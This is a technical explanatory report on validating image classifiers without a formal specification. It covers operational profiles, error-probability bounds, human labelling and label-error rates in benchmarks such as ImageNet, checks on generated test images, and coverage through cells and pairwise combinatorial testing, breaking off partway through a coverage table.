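# Validating image classifiers without a formal specification: human judgement, coverage and sampling

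## What has to be estimated, and why no specification settles it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign", "no entry" or "speed limit 50". Most current classifiers are neural networks, so no programmer writes the rule that leads from picture to label. Instead, engineers collect pictures that people have labelled, and a training procedure adjusts many numerical parameters until the network's answers mostly agree with those labels. Before anyone relies on the classifier, somebody has to validate it, which means gathering evidence that it will give the right label often enough where people intend to use it.

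Validation of most safety-critical software starts from a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. An image classifier has none, because it should give the label that a competent person would give, and nobody knows how to write this requirement as a rule over pixels. Validation therefore means estimating how often the classifier will be wrong.

### From pixels to a label

To the program, a picture is a grid of numbers. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has three colour values per pixel, or 12,288 numbers, usually between 0 and 255. In a standard network, as described in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018), each unit in a layer multiplies the previous layer's values by fixed weights, sums them, adds a constant and, in the most common design, replaces a negative result with zero. The last layer has one unit per label, and the classifier returns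 the label whose unit has the largest value.

The classifier's computation is fully defined, and a patient person given the weights could work out its answer with pencil and paper. However, there is no definition of the answer it should give.

### Why a sorting routine has a specification and a sign classifier does not

Unlike an image classifier, a routine that sorts a list of numbers has a formal specification. It requires that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it, and that the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Both conditions depend only on the input and the output, so a second program can check any answer, and a proof can show that the routine is correct for every possible list.

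Braking rules are similar. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the requirement that a moving vehicle keep a minimum distance from any object as straightforward to specify. The paper describes formal verification as taking a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to be checked. The verifier reports whether the property holds and, if it does not, typically gives a counterexample, which is a run of the system that breaks the property. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) lists wheel braking systems among the real systems that engineers have verified by model checking, an automatic search through every state that a model of the system can reach.

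"Label a stop sign as a stop sign" is hard to specify in terms of pixels. A first draft might require a red octagon with four white letters, but red is not a fixed range of pixel values, because the same paint gives orange pixel values at sunset and nearly black ones at dusk. The octagon is not regular when seen from the side, and snow may hide half of it. A stop sign in an advertisement on the back of a bus meets the draft, but a driver should ignore it. Every repair adds another term, such as "sunset", "partly hidden" or "advertisement", that needs its own definition over pixels.

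In the white paper *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, engineers from aviation, rail and car companies, followed the same regress for "pedestrian". The dictionary's "person going on foot" excludes somebody in a wheelchair. "Person" includes them but leads on to "human", and the chain of definitions never reaches a fixed point. They concede that any non-mathematical definition has this problem, but it is worse for machine learning because the concept in the requirement is so far from the data the system receives.

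Valid inputs are no easier to specify than correct outputs. According to *CAMUS* (2019), a proposal for verifying perception systems with the help of simulators, every grid of values in the permitted range is technically an image, but few of these grids make sense, and there is no way to describe which ones do. A specification would have to define both the images it applies to and the right answer for each, and neither definition is available.

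Image classifiers lack a formal specification because of the kind of task they perform, not because developers overlooked it. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, observe that engineers turn to machine learning because they cannot state clear requirements for the task. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, note that if testers had direct access to the function that assigns correct labels, there would be no need to train a network to approximate it.

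If nobody knows what a system should do, Fisher and colleagues ask, "then how can we verify it?" They raise the question about autonomous machines in general, where software replaces a driver or pilot whose duties have never been fully written down. They suggest deriving requirements from what licensing examiners test and from the abilities examiners take for granted, which presumably include recognising a half-covered stop sign.

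In their self-driving car example, they hold that engineers can verify the car's decision-making software against the rules of the road. Sign and pedestrian recognition enters only as a degree of confidence, which feeds the car's risk analysis through rules such as slowing down when confidence in the perceptions is low. An engineer can check that the car follows such a rule, but that does not establish whether the confidence is deserved. Their open research challenges include how to verify systems that use machine learning at all. According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), specifications for learning-based perception modules are still missing.

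### What people have managed to specify instead

Several groups specify something closely related to the classifier instead. Seshia and colleagues recommend specifying the whole vehicle, because a minimum-distance rule can be stated without referring to any learned component. The toolkit in *VERIFAI* (2019) takes the same approach, because its developers consider it "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to specify a perception component formally. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* uses "perception contracts", which give a set of outputs for each true state of the vehicle. The set must include whatever the perception module may report in that state. If the real module satisfies the contract, a proof can show, for example, that the car never leaves its lane.

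This works well for distances and lane positions, which are physical quantities. It helps less with signs, since the natural system-level rule, "the car halts at every stop sign", still depends on what counts as a stop sign. A simulator avoids this problem because its settings record where the sign stands. *CAMUS* likewise uses the simulator's settings to define what a pedestrian is. The guarantee then covers pedestrians as the simulator draws them, and somebody still has to argue that real pedestrians look enough like the simulated ones.

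A specification can also require that answers not change when a picture is altered. Hu and colleagues ran experiments with about 2,000 people to find how far frost, blur, brightness and five other alterations can go before people get worse at recognising cars. Within that range, they require that the classifier's accuracy not fall and that its answers stay the same. For frost, on a scale where 0 means no harmful visible change, the limits were 0.84 for accuracy and 0.91 for unchanged answers. A machine can check these requirements, and ResNet50, a widely used network, failed on altered pictures that people read without trouble. But the accuracy requirement still needs correct labels for the original pictures, and stability alone proves little. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the extreme case of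 a classifier that is perfectly stable but useless because it answers "dogs" to every picture.

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, wrote specifications in terms of concepts and checked them using CLIP, a model that links images with text. This makes requirements easier to express, but it means relying on one learned model's representation of the concepts to evaluate another.

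Delseny and colleagues conclude that the labelled dataset has to count as part of the specification, and may be the only way to specify some functions. People assign the labels, so the standard of correctness is human judgement of each image.

### The terms of the estimate

A hypothetical classifier reads traffic signs in images from a car's camera. Of these images, 90% show a sign in clear light, 9% in rain or at dusk, and 1% in snow, in glare or partly hidden by an object.

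The *oracle* is whatever decides whether the classifier's answer to an image is correct. Here it is a person who looks at the photograph, and if she calls it a stop sign, "stop sign" becomes the reference label for that image. In the notation of Dunn and colleagues, the oracle is a function O, and a test on image x fails when the classifier's answer differs from O(x). (People mislabel some images too, which matters once the classifier's own errors are rare.)

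The *operational profile* is the probability distribution of the images the classifier will receive in use. The shares of 90%, 9% and 1% are a coarse version of it; a full profile would also give the frequency of each kind of sign, distance and camera angle. A list of situations without their probabilities is not enough. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026), which compares language models with older safety-critical software, makes the same point about the conditions in which autonomous vehicles are meant to operate.

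*Coverage* is the share of listed test obligations that at least one test has met. In ordinary software, the obligations may be the program's statements, and Sun and colleagues note that a test suite with 100% statement coverage executes every statement at least once. For the sign classifier, they may be combinations of sign and weather. A test set with stop signs in clear light and in rain but none in snow covers two of the three stop-sign combinations. High coverage shows that the tests include many of the listed cases, but not whether the classifier got them right.

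An *adversarial example* is an image altered, usually on purpose, so that the classifier mislabels it although a person would not. For example, changing each colour value in a photograph of a stop sign by two units might make the classifier label it "speed limit 50", even though the photograph looks the same to any driver. Such images have almost no weight in an ordinary operational profile, so a random sample of road photographs will hardly ever contain one.

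The quantity to estimate is the *error probability*, the probability that the classifier mislabels the next image from the operational profile. Zhao and colleagues, who call it the probability of misclassification per input, define it as

λ = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx

where the integral runs over all possible images x. The error indicator I(x) equals 1 if the classifier mislabels x and 0 otherwise, and Op(x) is the probability density that the profile gives to x. The formula adds up the mislabelled images, each weighted by how likely it is to turn up. With three weather conditions it reduces to a weighted sum of three error rates. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the true rates are these:

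| Condition | Share of images | Error rate | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear light | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| Rain or dusk | 9% | 1% | 0.0009 |
| Snow, glare or partial occlusion | 1% | 10% | 0.0010 |
| All images | 100% | | 0.0028 |

The classifier then mislabels about one image in 357, and the rarest condition contributes slightly more errors than the commonest.

The definition counts all errors equally. Zhao and colleagues mention a traffic-light classifier for which reading red as green endangers safety, while reading green as red only hurts performance. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that records stating only that an error occurred, and not which kind, can support dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. The type of every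 error is therefore worth recording, even if the headline figure is a single λ.

### Why benchmark accuracy may be the wrong number

Developers usually report accuracy, the share of correct answers on a fixed set of labelled images. Zhao and colleagues point out that this estimates the error probability only if the test set statistically represents the operational profile. They add that this may well not be the case, because people tend to balance the categories in training data so that the network learns all of them.

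The table shows how much the mixture of images can affect the error rate. On a benchmark with equal numbers of images from the three conditions, the same classifier would have an error rate of 3.7%, about thirteen times the true λ. On a benchmark of clear-light photographs, its error rate would be 0.1%, about a third of λ. Both figures would be correct for their benchmarks, but those benchmarks contain different mixtures of images from the one that defines λ.

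Language models offer a case with measured scores. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another, so that a change in the assumed mix of the two tasks, and in nothing else, substantially changed its inferred reliability. (The mixes were illustrative; nobody had measured what users actually ask.)

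The profile therefore needs its own evidence. Delseny and colleagues say that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. The obvious way to learn the distribution is to record real use. As a precedent, Salako and Muhammad cite a large American field trial of connected vehicles, which recorded sensor data with synchronised video that analysts later annotated for lighting, weather and road geometry. Similar recordings for the sign classifier would show whether snow and glare really make up 1% of the images, or 3%.

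### What a run of correct answers supports

Suppose testers draw n images at random from the profile, people label them, and the classifier gets every one right. The observed error rate is zero, but this doesn't show that λ is zero. A *confidence bound* is a limit on how large λ could still be.

If the true error probability is p, each answer is correct with probability 1 − p, and n independent answers are all correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, n has to be large enough that a classifier with error probability p would produce such a clean run at most 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for n gives

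n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Supporting the claim that λ is below p therefore takes 2,995 images classified without an error for p = 1 in 1,000, and 29,956 for p = 1 in 10,000. In general, n ≈ 3/p, so lowering p tenfold requires ten times as many labels, and a claim of one in a million would require about three million.

The 95% means that a classifier with an error probability at or above the limit would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular classifier is below the limit. The classifier in the table, with λ = 0.0028, would classify 3,000 images without an error about once in 4,500 attempts. Good classifiers can also fail. One with a true error probability of 1 in 2,000, half the limit, would still make at least one mistake in 3,000 images nearly four times out of five. Testers who decide beforehand to allow one error need about 4,740 images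 to support the same claim.

The arithmetic assumes that the images are independent, that they come from a stable profile, and that the classifier doesn't change. Salako and Muhammad, who work with the same kind of model, say independence is approximate at best, because successive inputs on a journey resemble one another. For example, thirty video frames of one stop sign are much closer to one observation than to thirty.

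The bound for all images does not apply to each condition separately, either. A random sample of 3,000 would contain only about 30 images with snow, glare or occlusion, and even if the classifier got all 30 right, we could conclude only that its error rate on such images is below 9.5%. Buying more random images is an expensive way to get enough of them, and a large part of validation is choosing images more cleverly.

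Testers first write down the claim, specifying the version of the classifier, the operational profile, the limit on λ and the confidence level. People then supply reference labels, and someone checks how reliable those labels are. Testers divide the possible images into cells, measure coverage, choose which images to label and compute the error probability with its uncertainty. They also search every cell for adversarial examples and estimate how often small changes to an image cause errors. Finally, they combine the results into one figure and decide whether it supports the claim.

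## Using people to decide which answers are correct

Testers need about 3,000 random images, each with a reference label, to claim that the sign classifier errs on fewer than one image in 1,000. They have to decide what labellers see, which answers they can give and how many labellers judge each image. These choices matter more as the classifier improves, because once it errs less often than the labellers, most of its apparent errors are labelling mistakes.

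Much of the evidence about labelling comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes such as "school bus" and "cucumber". Researchers use its 50,000 validation images as a standard test, and several groups have relabelled them.

### What the labeller sees and may answer

ImageNet's creators searched the internet for pictures of a class and asked people whether each picture contained that class. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) shows that people accepted wrong labels, such as "quill" for a picture of a feather boa and "passenger car" for a school bus, because each label looked plausible when there was no alternative to compare it with.

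Choosing from a list avoids this problem, but nobody can choose sensibly among 1,000 classes. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) therefore collected a few candidate labels for each image in a sample of 10,000, then asked people to pick one for each object. Beyer and colleagues took their candidates from the answers of six image models. These candidates, an average of 7.4 per image, included 97.1% of the labels that five experts had given to 256 trial images. Labellers then saw up to eight candidates at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to each if they were 95% sure, and "maybe" otherwise.

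A list of forty traffic signs fits on one screen, so the sign labellers can choose from the whole list and need no proposals. They should not see the classifier's answer, because it might sway them.

Labellers also need to know how closely to look. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators relabel the validation images for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They first asked the annotators to label every visible object, including objects a few dozen pixels wide that people could recognise only from context after zooming in. The labels then depended on each annotator's patience, so the researchers told the annotators to label whatever stands out on first viewing instead.

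Suppose the sign classifier receives an image of a speed-limit sign that is too far away for anyone to read its number. A labeller who watches the next second of video, as the car gets closer, learns that the limit is 50. If she sees only the pixels that the classifier received, she has to answer "cannot tell". Before labelling starts, testers should decide whether their claim is about what stands beside the road, which calls for the first label, or about what a competent person could read in the image, which calls for the second. Volkov and colleagues sometimes used information from outside the image. They changed one label from Saharan horned viper to sidewinder, a snake that looks almost the same to a non-expert, after tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

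Comparison pictures are a common aid, but it is unclear how much they help. Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Perspective*, tested them on a related task, in which crowd workers confirmed an image's label and then rated how unusual the image was for its class. Four groups of 50 workers saw different sets of comparison pictures, and each worker judged only six images. The group with the fullest set did best on average at spotting unusual images, but the differences in precision and recall were not statistically significant.

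If labellers must always name a sign, some of their answers will be guesses, so "cannot tell" should be an option. It is harder to decide what to do with those images. Beyer and colleagues discarded 3,163 images, 6.3% of the set, because their procedure left no candidate label for them. That may be acceptable for comparing classifiers, but it is a poor way to estimate λ, since the discarded images are presumably harder than the rest and the car's camera will keep capturing images like them. If labellers cannot read 30 of the 3,000 sign images, testers can report an error rate for the other 2,970 and say what they left out. Counting all 30 as errors would put the error rate at 1% even if the classifier got every other image right. The best solution is probably to add "unreadable" to the classifier's own list of labels, so that these images have a right answer too.

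Some images need several labels. Volkov and colleagues found objects from more than one class in 33.3% of the validation images. Their main scoring rule, which they call permissive, accepts any of the valid labels. Under this rule, EVA-02, a large image classifier, scored 91.4% on whole images but 77.8% on crops that each contained a single labelled object. Cropping also removes context, which may explain part of the drop. If a camera frame shows both a stop sign and a no-entry sign, testers have to say which one the classifier should name.

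### How many people, and how to combine their answers

Suppose each labeller is wrong on 5% of images and the labellers err independently. Even if all wrong answers agree, a majority of three is wrong with probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%, and a majority of five about 0.1% of the time. Testers can ask two people first and a third only when those two disagree. With two possible answers, this gives the same result as a majority of three but needs about 6,300 judgements for 3,000 images instead of 9,000.

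The assumption that labellers err independently is weak, because a half-covered sign that misleads one person will probably mislead the next. If 1% of the signs mislead nearly everybody, extra labellers cannot bring the label error below about 1%. Volkov and colleagues warn that majority voting reduces random errors but leaves annotators' systematic biases in place. They cite an earlier finding that one expert label is better than the average of ten crowd labels when the classes are hard to tell apart.

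A majority vote also gives careful and careless labellers equal weight. Dawid and Skene published a model in 1979 that estimates each labeller's error rates without knowing any true label. Let p(k) be the share of images whose true label is k, and let πⱼ(k, l) be the probability that labeller j answers l when the truth is k. If the labellers err independently once the true label is fixed, the probability that an image's true label is k, given the answers l₁, l₂ and so on, is proportional to

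p(k) × π₁(k, l₁) × π₂(k, l₂) × …

The labellers' error rates are unknown at the start, so the calculation estimates them iteratively. It takes the majority votes as provisional labels, uses them to estimate how often each labeller confuses one label with another, and then uses those rates to recompute the probability of each label. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates barely change.

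Suppose the model estimates that Anna confuses the 50 and 80 signs 2% of the time, while Ben and Carl each do so 30% of the time. Anna answers "50" and the other two answer "80". Under the model, the probability of these three answers is 0.98 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0882 if the sign is a 50 and 0.02 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0098 if it is an 80. If both signs are equally common, the sign is a 50 with probability 0.9, although the majority answered "80".

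Beyer and colleagues collected five judgements per task and combined them with this model. They also tried majority voting, which they found worked well, but not as well as the model. Of the labels that majority voting accepted, 90.8% matched the experts' labels, but it accepted only 71.8% of the labels the experts had given.

The Dawid-Skene model still assumes that labellers make errors independently. If four labellers share a misconception about a rare sign and a fifth labels it correctly, the model will rate the fifth as unreliable. Testers can guard against this by mixing in control images that experts have already labelled, which also shows how accurate the whole group is.

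Labellers sometimes disagree because an image is ambiguous, not because they are careless. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human Uncertainty Makes Classification More Robust*, collected about 50 judgements for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures in ten classes. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, keeps the full distribution of answers. If 30 of 50 people call a blurred picture a cat and 20 call it a dog, a majority vote records "cat", and a classifier that answers "dog" is marked wrong even though 40% of the people gave the same answer. Such images are worth reporting separately.

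### How often published labels are wrong

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten widely used test sets for wrong labels. They used a classifier's predicted probabilities to flag suspicious labels and showed flagged examples to five crowd workers each. For images, the workers saw the existing label and the classifier's alternative, with example pictures of both, and said whether the image showed the first, the second, both or neither. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers supported it. For five of the image sets, the results were:

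| Test set | Images | Flagged | Confirmed wrong | Share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (ten classes) | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| Caltech-256 (photographs of objects) | 29,780 | 2,360 | 458 | 1.54% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 10,000 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |

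These shares are lower bounds, because people checked only the images that the classifier had flagged. For ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues then asked experts to review 934 flagged and 1,000 unflagged images. The experts spent 67 seconds on each image, compared with the crowd workers' 5, and looked up unfamiliar classes. They found label problems in 41.4% of the flagged images and 16.0% of the unflagged ones. Since 89% of the images were unflagged, the first search had missed most of the problems, and the estimated share of ImageNet images with label problems rose from 6% to about 20%. The experts initially agreed on only 77% of the images and settled the rest by discussion.

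Volkov and colleagues put the error rate at about 12%, compared with 20% in the expert review. Most of the gap seems to come from different definitions of an error. In roughly half of the expert review's problem cases, the existing label was right but a second label also fitted. Excluding these cases reduces the 20% to about 9%. The 12% already excludes them. It consists of the 8.3% of images whose old label is not among the new ones and a further 3.8% that show no object from any of the 1,000 classes.

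The share of images with several labels depends even more on the procedure. Volkov and colleagues report that four earlier projects found shares between 11.0% and 21.6%, and attribute their own 33.3% to starting with exhaustive labelling. The projects also differed in scope. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) notes that one covered 40% of the validation set, while Beyer and colleagues set out to correct all of it.

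Volkov and colleagues repeatedly had to revise their rules and return to images they had already labelled, because of questions such as whether a toy gun is a gun or a face in a mirror is a face. They had wrongly expected that analysing known problems would let them write reliable guidelines in advance, which trained annotators could then simply apply. The sign labellers will face similar questions, such as whether to count a stop sign reflected in a shop window. A small pilot round would reveal many of these cases before the main budget is spent.

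ImageNet's error rates probably overstate the problem for traffic signs. Traffic signs are designed to be told apart at a glance, whereas many ImageNet classes are animal species that only specialists can distinguish. But even the 0.15% error rate for handwritten digits is higher than a claimed error rate of one in 1,000.

### What wrong labels do to the estimate

Let q be the probability that a reference label is wrong, and m the probability that the classifier's answer differs from the reference label. If the classifier and the labellers err independently, and always choose the same wrong label when both err, then

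m = λ(1 − q) + (1 − λ)q

The first term covers the classifier's errors on correctly labelled images. The second covers its correct answers on wrongly labelled ones, which look like errors. For a classifier that errs on 1% of images and labels that are wrong on 2%, m is 0.98% + 1.98% = 2.96%. Testers who took every mismatch for an error would report almost three times the true rate. (If the two never chose the same wrong label, m would be 2.98%.)

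The distortion grows as the classifier improves. The sign classifier has a λ of 0.28%, so with the same labels, testers would see about 68 mismatches in 3,000 images, and the classifier would be right in about 60 of them.

If we know q, we can solve the equation for the error probability:

λ = (m − q) / (1 − 2q)

In the first example, this gives (0.0296 − 0.02) / 0.96 = 0.01, the correct value. However, the formula subtracts two numbers of similar size, so a small error in q has a large effect on the result. Suppose experts check 256 reference labels and find five wrong. The estimate of q is then about 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6% to 4.5%. With m at 2.96%, the corrected λ could be anything from zero to about 2.4%.

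A more serious problem arises when people and the classifier make the same mistakes. In the table, the classifier's error rate stays at 1% and the label error rate at 2%, and only the number of shared mistakes per 10,000 images changes.

| Shared mistakes | Only the classifier wrong | Only the label wrong | Both wrong, same answer | Mismatches | Corrected λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As many as chance predicts | 98 | 198 | 2 | 296 | 1.0% |
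| Half of the classifier's errors | 50 | 150 | 50 | 200 | 0% |
| All of the classifier's errors | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | −1.0% |

In the second row, the formula gives an error rate of zero for a classifier that is wrong on one image in 100. If c is the probability that the classifier and the reference label give the same wrong answer, then m = λ + q − 2c. Comparing the classifier with its reference labels cannot reveal c, because shared mistakes look the same as correct answers.

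People and classifiers are likely to make some of the same mistakes, because both struggle with distant or snow-covered signs and because a classifier may have learned from labels that the same kind of people produced. Beyer and colleagues found some evidence of the second effect. Pictures of desktop computers usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so a system that picked a valid label at random would match ImageNet's label only about 30% of the time. Two leading classifiers matched it 71.1% of the time, presumably because they had learned which label ImageNet's procedure tends to produce.

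Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 classifiers on the ImageNet images with wrong but correctable labels. NASNet, a large network, ranked first when scored against the wrong labels and 29th against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a small network, went from last to first. Part of this reversal is expected, because no answer can match both the wrong label and the corrected one, but the larger networks also reproduced the wrong labels more often.

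Reviewing the mismatches is more reliable than using the formula. An expert can look at each of the 68 images with both answers, without knowing which came from the classifier, and this will remove most of the false alarms. To find shared mistakes, she also has to check a random sample of the matches. If she checks 300 and finds no errors, then by the rule n ≈ 3/p, up to about 1% of all matches could still be wrong, which is ten times the limit for a claim of one error in 1,000. For a claim that strict, nearly every image needs an expert-quality label.

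Beyer and colleagues kept the original label without human review whenever all their models agreed with it, which reduced the images to judge from 50,000 to 24,889. This is reasonable for repairing a benchmark with limited resources, but people would not review any images where the models and the original label made the same mistake.

### Checking generated and altered images

Some tests use images that a program has generated or altered. Before the classifier's response to such an image counts as an error, a person has to confirm that the classifier should be able to handle the image and that the intended label is still correct.

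In *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers*, Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2020) trained a generator that takes an intended label and a short list of numbers and produces a new image of that class. Whenever the classifier's answer differed from the intended label, they recorded a possible fault. They collected 1,000 possible faults in each of four experiments, which used handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They either drew the numbers at random or searched for images that made the classifier uncertain. People then judged whether each image and its label were valid.

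| Images | Method | Generated | Possible faults | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Random | 300,256 | 1,000 | 663 |
| Digits | Search | 3,324 | 1,000 | 310 |
| Clothing | Random | 12,128 | 1,000 | 687 |
| Clothing | Search | 3,617 | 1,000 | 542 |

Without the human check, the search on digits would have overstated the number of faults more than threefold. This can happen even with a good generator. In the random experiment on digits, the 337 invalid cases were only about one in 890 of all generated images, but they made up a third of the possible faults because a good classifier tends not to classify a malformed "4" as a 4. The search made the problem worse, since images that are hard for a classifier are often hard for people too. The generator also did not reliably produce realistic images for two harder tasks, CIFAR-10 and photographs of airport runways.

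Each check took about two seconds. Byun and colleagues rightly argue that answering a yes-or-no question is much easier than labelling an image from scratch, but this kind of question also led people to accept "quill" for a feather boa. Someone who sees a shape halfway between 4 and 9 may say yes to either label. It is safer to hide the intended label, ask people what the image shows, and offer "nothing recognisable" as an answer.

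*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2023) reports a larger study with five generators, three classification tasks and 220 human assessors. Automated validity checkers accepted 84% of the generated inputs, but some of these no longer matched their intended label. The checkers agreed with the human assessors in 78% of cases, so they can reduce the number of images people need to review but cannot replace human assessment.

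### Cheaper substitutes for a person

The cheapest substitute for human judgement of altered images is to reuse the original image's label. Sun and colleagues would ideally compare a network with perfect human perception, but having people label so many images costs too much. Instead, they take a correctly labelled image and require the network to give the same answer for every image within a fixed distance of it, usually measured on the pixel values.

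Pixel distance poorly reflects what people see. Shifting a photograph of a speed limit sign sideways by two pixels changes many of its pixel values but not the number on the sign, while darkening a few pixels can turn a distant 30 into an 80. Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, argue that the distance should reflect the features a person uses to classify the image. A person reading a handwritten digit, for example, ignores the background. Their definition of an adversarial example also requires the human label to stay the same, which many earlier definitions only assumed. That assumption is usually safe for very small alterations, but larger ones, including those made in deliberate attacks, need a human check. Reusing existing labels also doesn't work for a new photograph that resembles none of the labelled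 ones.

Experiments on human perception give a better-founded limit on how far an image may be altered. Hu and colleagues measured how much frost or blur people tolerate before they get worse at recognising cars, and within that range a tester can keep the original label without asking anyone. But the limits are based on average performance on pictures of cars. Blur that leaves a car recognisable may make the number on a small sign unreadable, so the sign testers would have to repeat the experiment with signs, preferably small ones.

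Testers can also compare several classifiers trained for the same task and treat disagreement as a sign of error. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon and Fleming, 2019) reports that this method missed mistakes that all the classifiers made and counted some correct answers as errors. Developers with the same training tend to use the same methods, which makes shared mistakes more likely. Using the comparison on three classifiers for recognising digits, Sekhon and Fleming counted 483 errors among 550 test images, which the method had altered to make the classifiers disagree. Without a human check, this count measures disagreements rather than actual errors.

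Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, are the newest candidates. Volkov and colleagues scored several of them against their new ImageNet labels. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave a valid label for 77.6% of the images, and SigLIP2-g, a model that matches images with short texts, did so for 89.0%. On the 2,763 images that had one valid label and whose original label was wrong, GPT-5.4 scored only 46.1% and SigLIP2-g only 42.6%. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the annotators saw suggestions from other models while they worked.

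Agreement between two such models is better evidence, but it doesn't prove that a label is correct. Volkov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g because their errors were largely unrelated, and looked only at images where both gave the same label. That label was still wrong in 4.7% of cases, far too often to test a claim of one error in 1,000. Newer models may do better, and forty signs are easier to label than 1,000 classes, but a tester would need human labels to measure the difference.

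The models are more useful for checking people's work. Volkov and colleagues describe an earlier case study on difficult images where GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, disagreed with trained annotators. When the annotators looked again, they adopted the model's answer, or added it to their own, in about half the cases. The conclusion was that people and models together label better than either alone. For the sign classifier, a vision-language model could flag doubtful reference labels for an expert. It could also label a large pool of images, and an estimator could then use a smaller, human-labelled sample to correct for errors in those labels.

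## Dividing the possible images into cells and measuring coverage

People can label a few thousand images of road signs, but the cars that use the classifier will produce millions. To argue that the labelled images represent the rest, testers divide the possible images into a finite number of parts, called *cells*, and count how many contain at least one labelled image. One cell might hold every image of a stop sign in rain at dusk.

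If the classifier gets one photograph from that cell right, this is evidence about the rest of the cell only under the *homogeneity assumption* that the images in a cell either all pass or all fail. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) traces the assumption to ordinary software testing, where testers expect inputs that run the same part of the code to fail together. That is often reasonable. If a line of code divides by the wrong variable, nearly every input that reaches it gives a wrong result.

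Photographs of stop signs in rain at dusk differ in many ways that the cell's description leaves out, and the classifier may misread some of them. If it misreads one in ten, a single random test will miss the problem nine times out of ten, and testers would need 29 random images from the cell for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) points out that adversarial examples are spread throughout the cells, which further weakens the assumption that one image can represent its cell.

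### Cells defined by named conditions

The most direct approach is to list the conditions that might affect the classifier. Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues recommend this in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) for software that detects other aircraft in camera images. The developer lists all the external conditions the system may meet, such as location, weather, time of day and traffic, and estimates how often each will occur. The test images have to span these conditions, ideally in proportions close to the estimated frequencies. The limits on errors may also vary, with more errors allowed in rare, less dangerous situations than when another aircraft is very close.

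Restricting the conditions in which the classifier has to work reduces the number of cells to cover. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, designed a hypothetical classifier for airport runway signs. It has to work only in normal light and clear visibility, on signs less than 75 metres away and within 20 degrees to either side. The pilot or another system then has to notice when a restriction no longer holds. A simulator can produce images for cells that a photographer might wait months to capture. Most of the images for this classifier came from a flight simulator, which produced about 30 labelled images a minute.

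For the road-sign classifier, testers might choose five conditions with four values each:

| Condition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | Stop | No entry | Speed limit | Any other |
| Weather | Clear | Rain | Snow | Fog |
| Light | Day | Dusk | Night | Low sun |
| Distance | Under 10 m | 10–25 m | 25–50 m | Over 50 m |
| Hidden part | None | Under a quarter | A quarter to a half | Over half |

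This gives 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, each a cell. With 29 images per cell, testers would need 29,696 labelled images, many showing scenes that rarely occur.

Combinatorial testing reduces the work by requiring only that every *pair* of values occur together in some test. There are ten ways to choose two of the five conditions, and each choice allows 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, so there are 160 pairs. One image covers ten of them, so at least 16 images are necessary. Sixteen are enough if no pair occurs twice. In the grid below, each entry gives the values for light, distance and hidden part, in that order.

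| | Clear | Rain | Snow | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1-1-1 | 2-2-2 | 3-3-3 | 4-4-4 |
| No entry | 2-3-4 | 1-4-3 | 4-1-2 | 3-2-1 |
| Speed limit | 3-4-2 | 4-3-1 | 1-2-4 | 2-1-3 |
| Any other | 4-2-3 | 3-1-4 | 2-4-1 | 1-3-2 |

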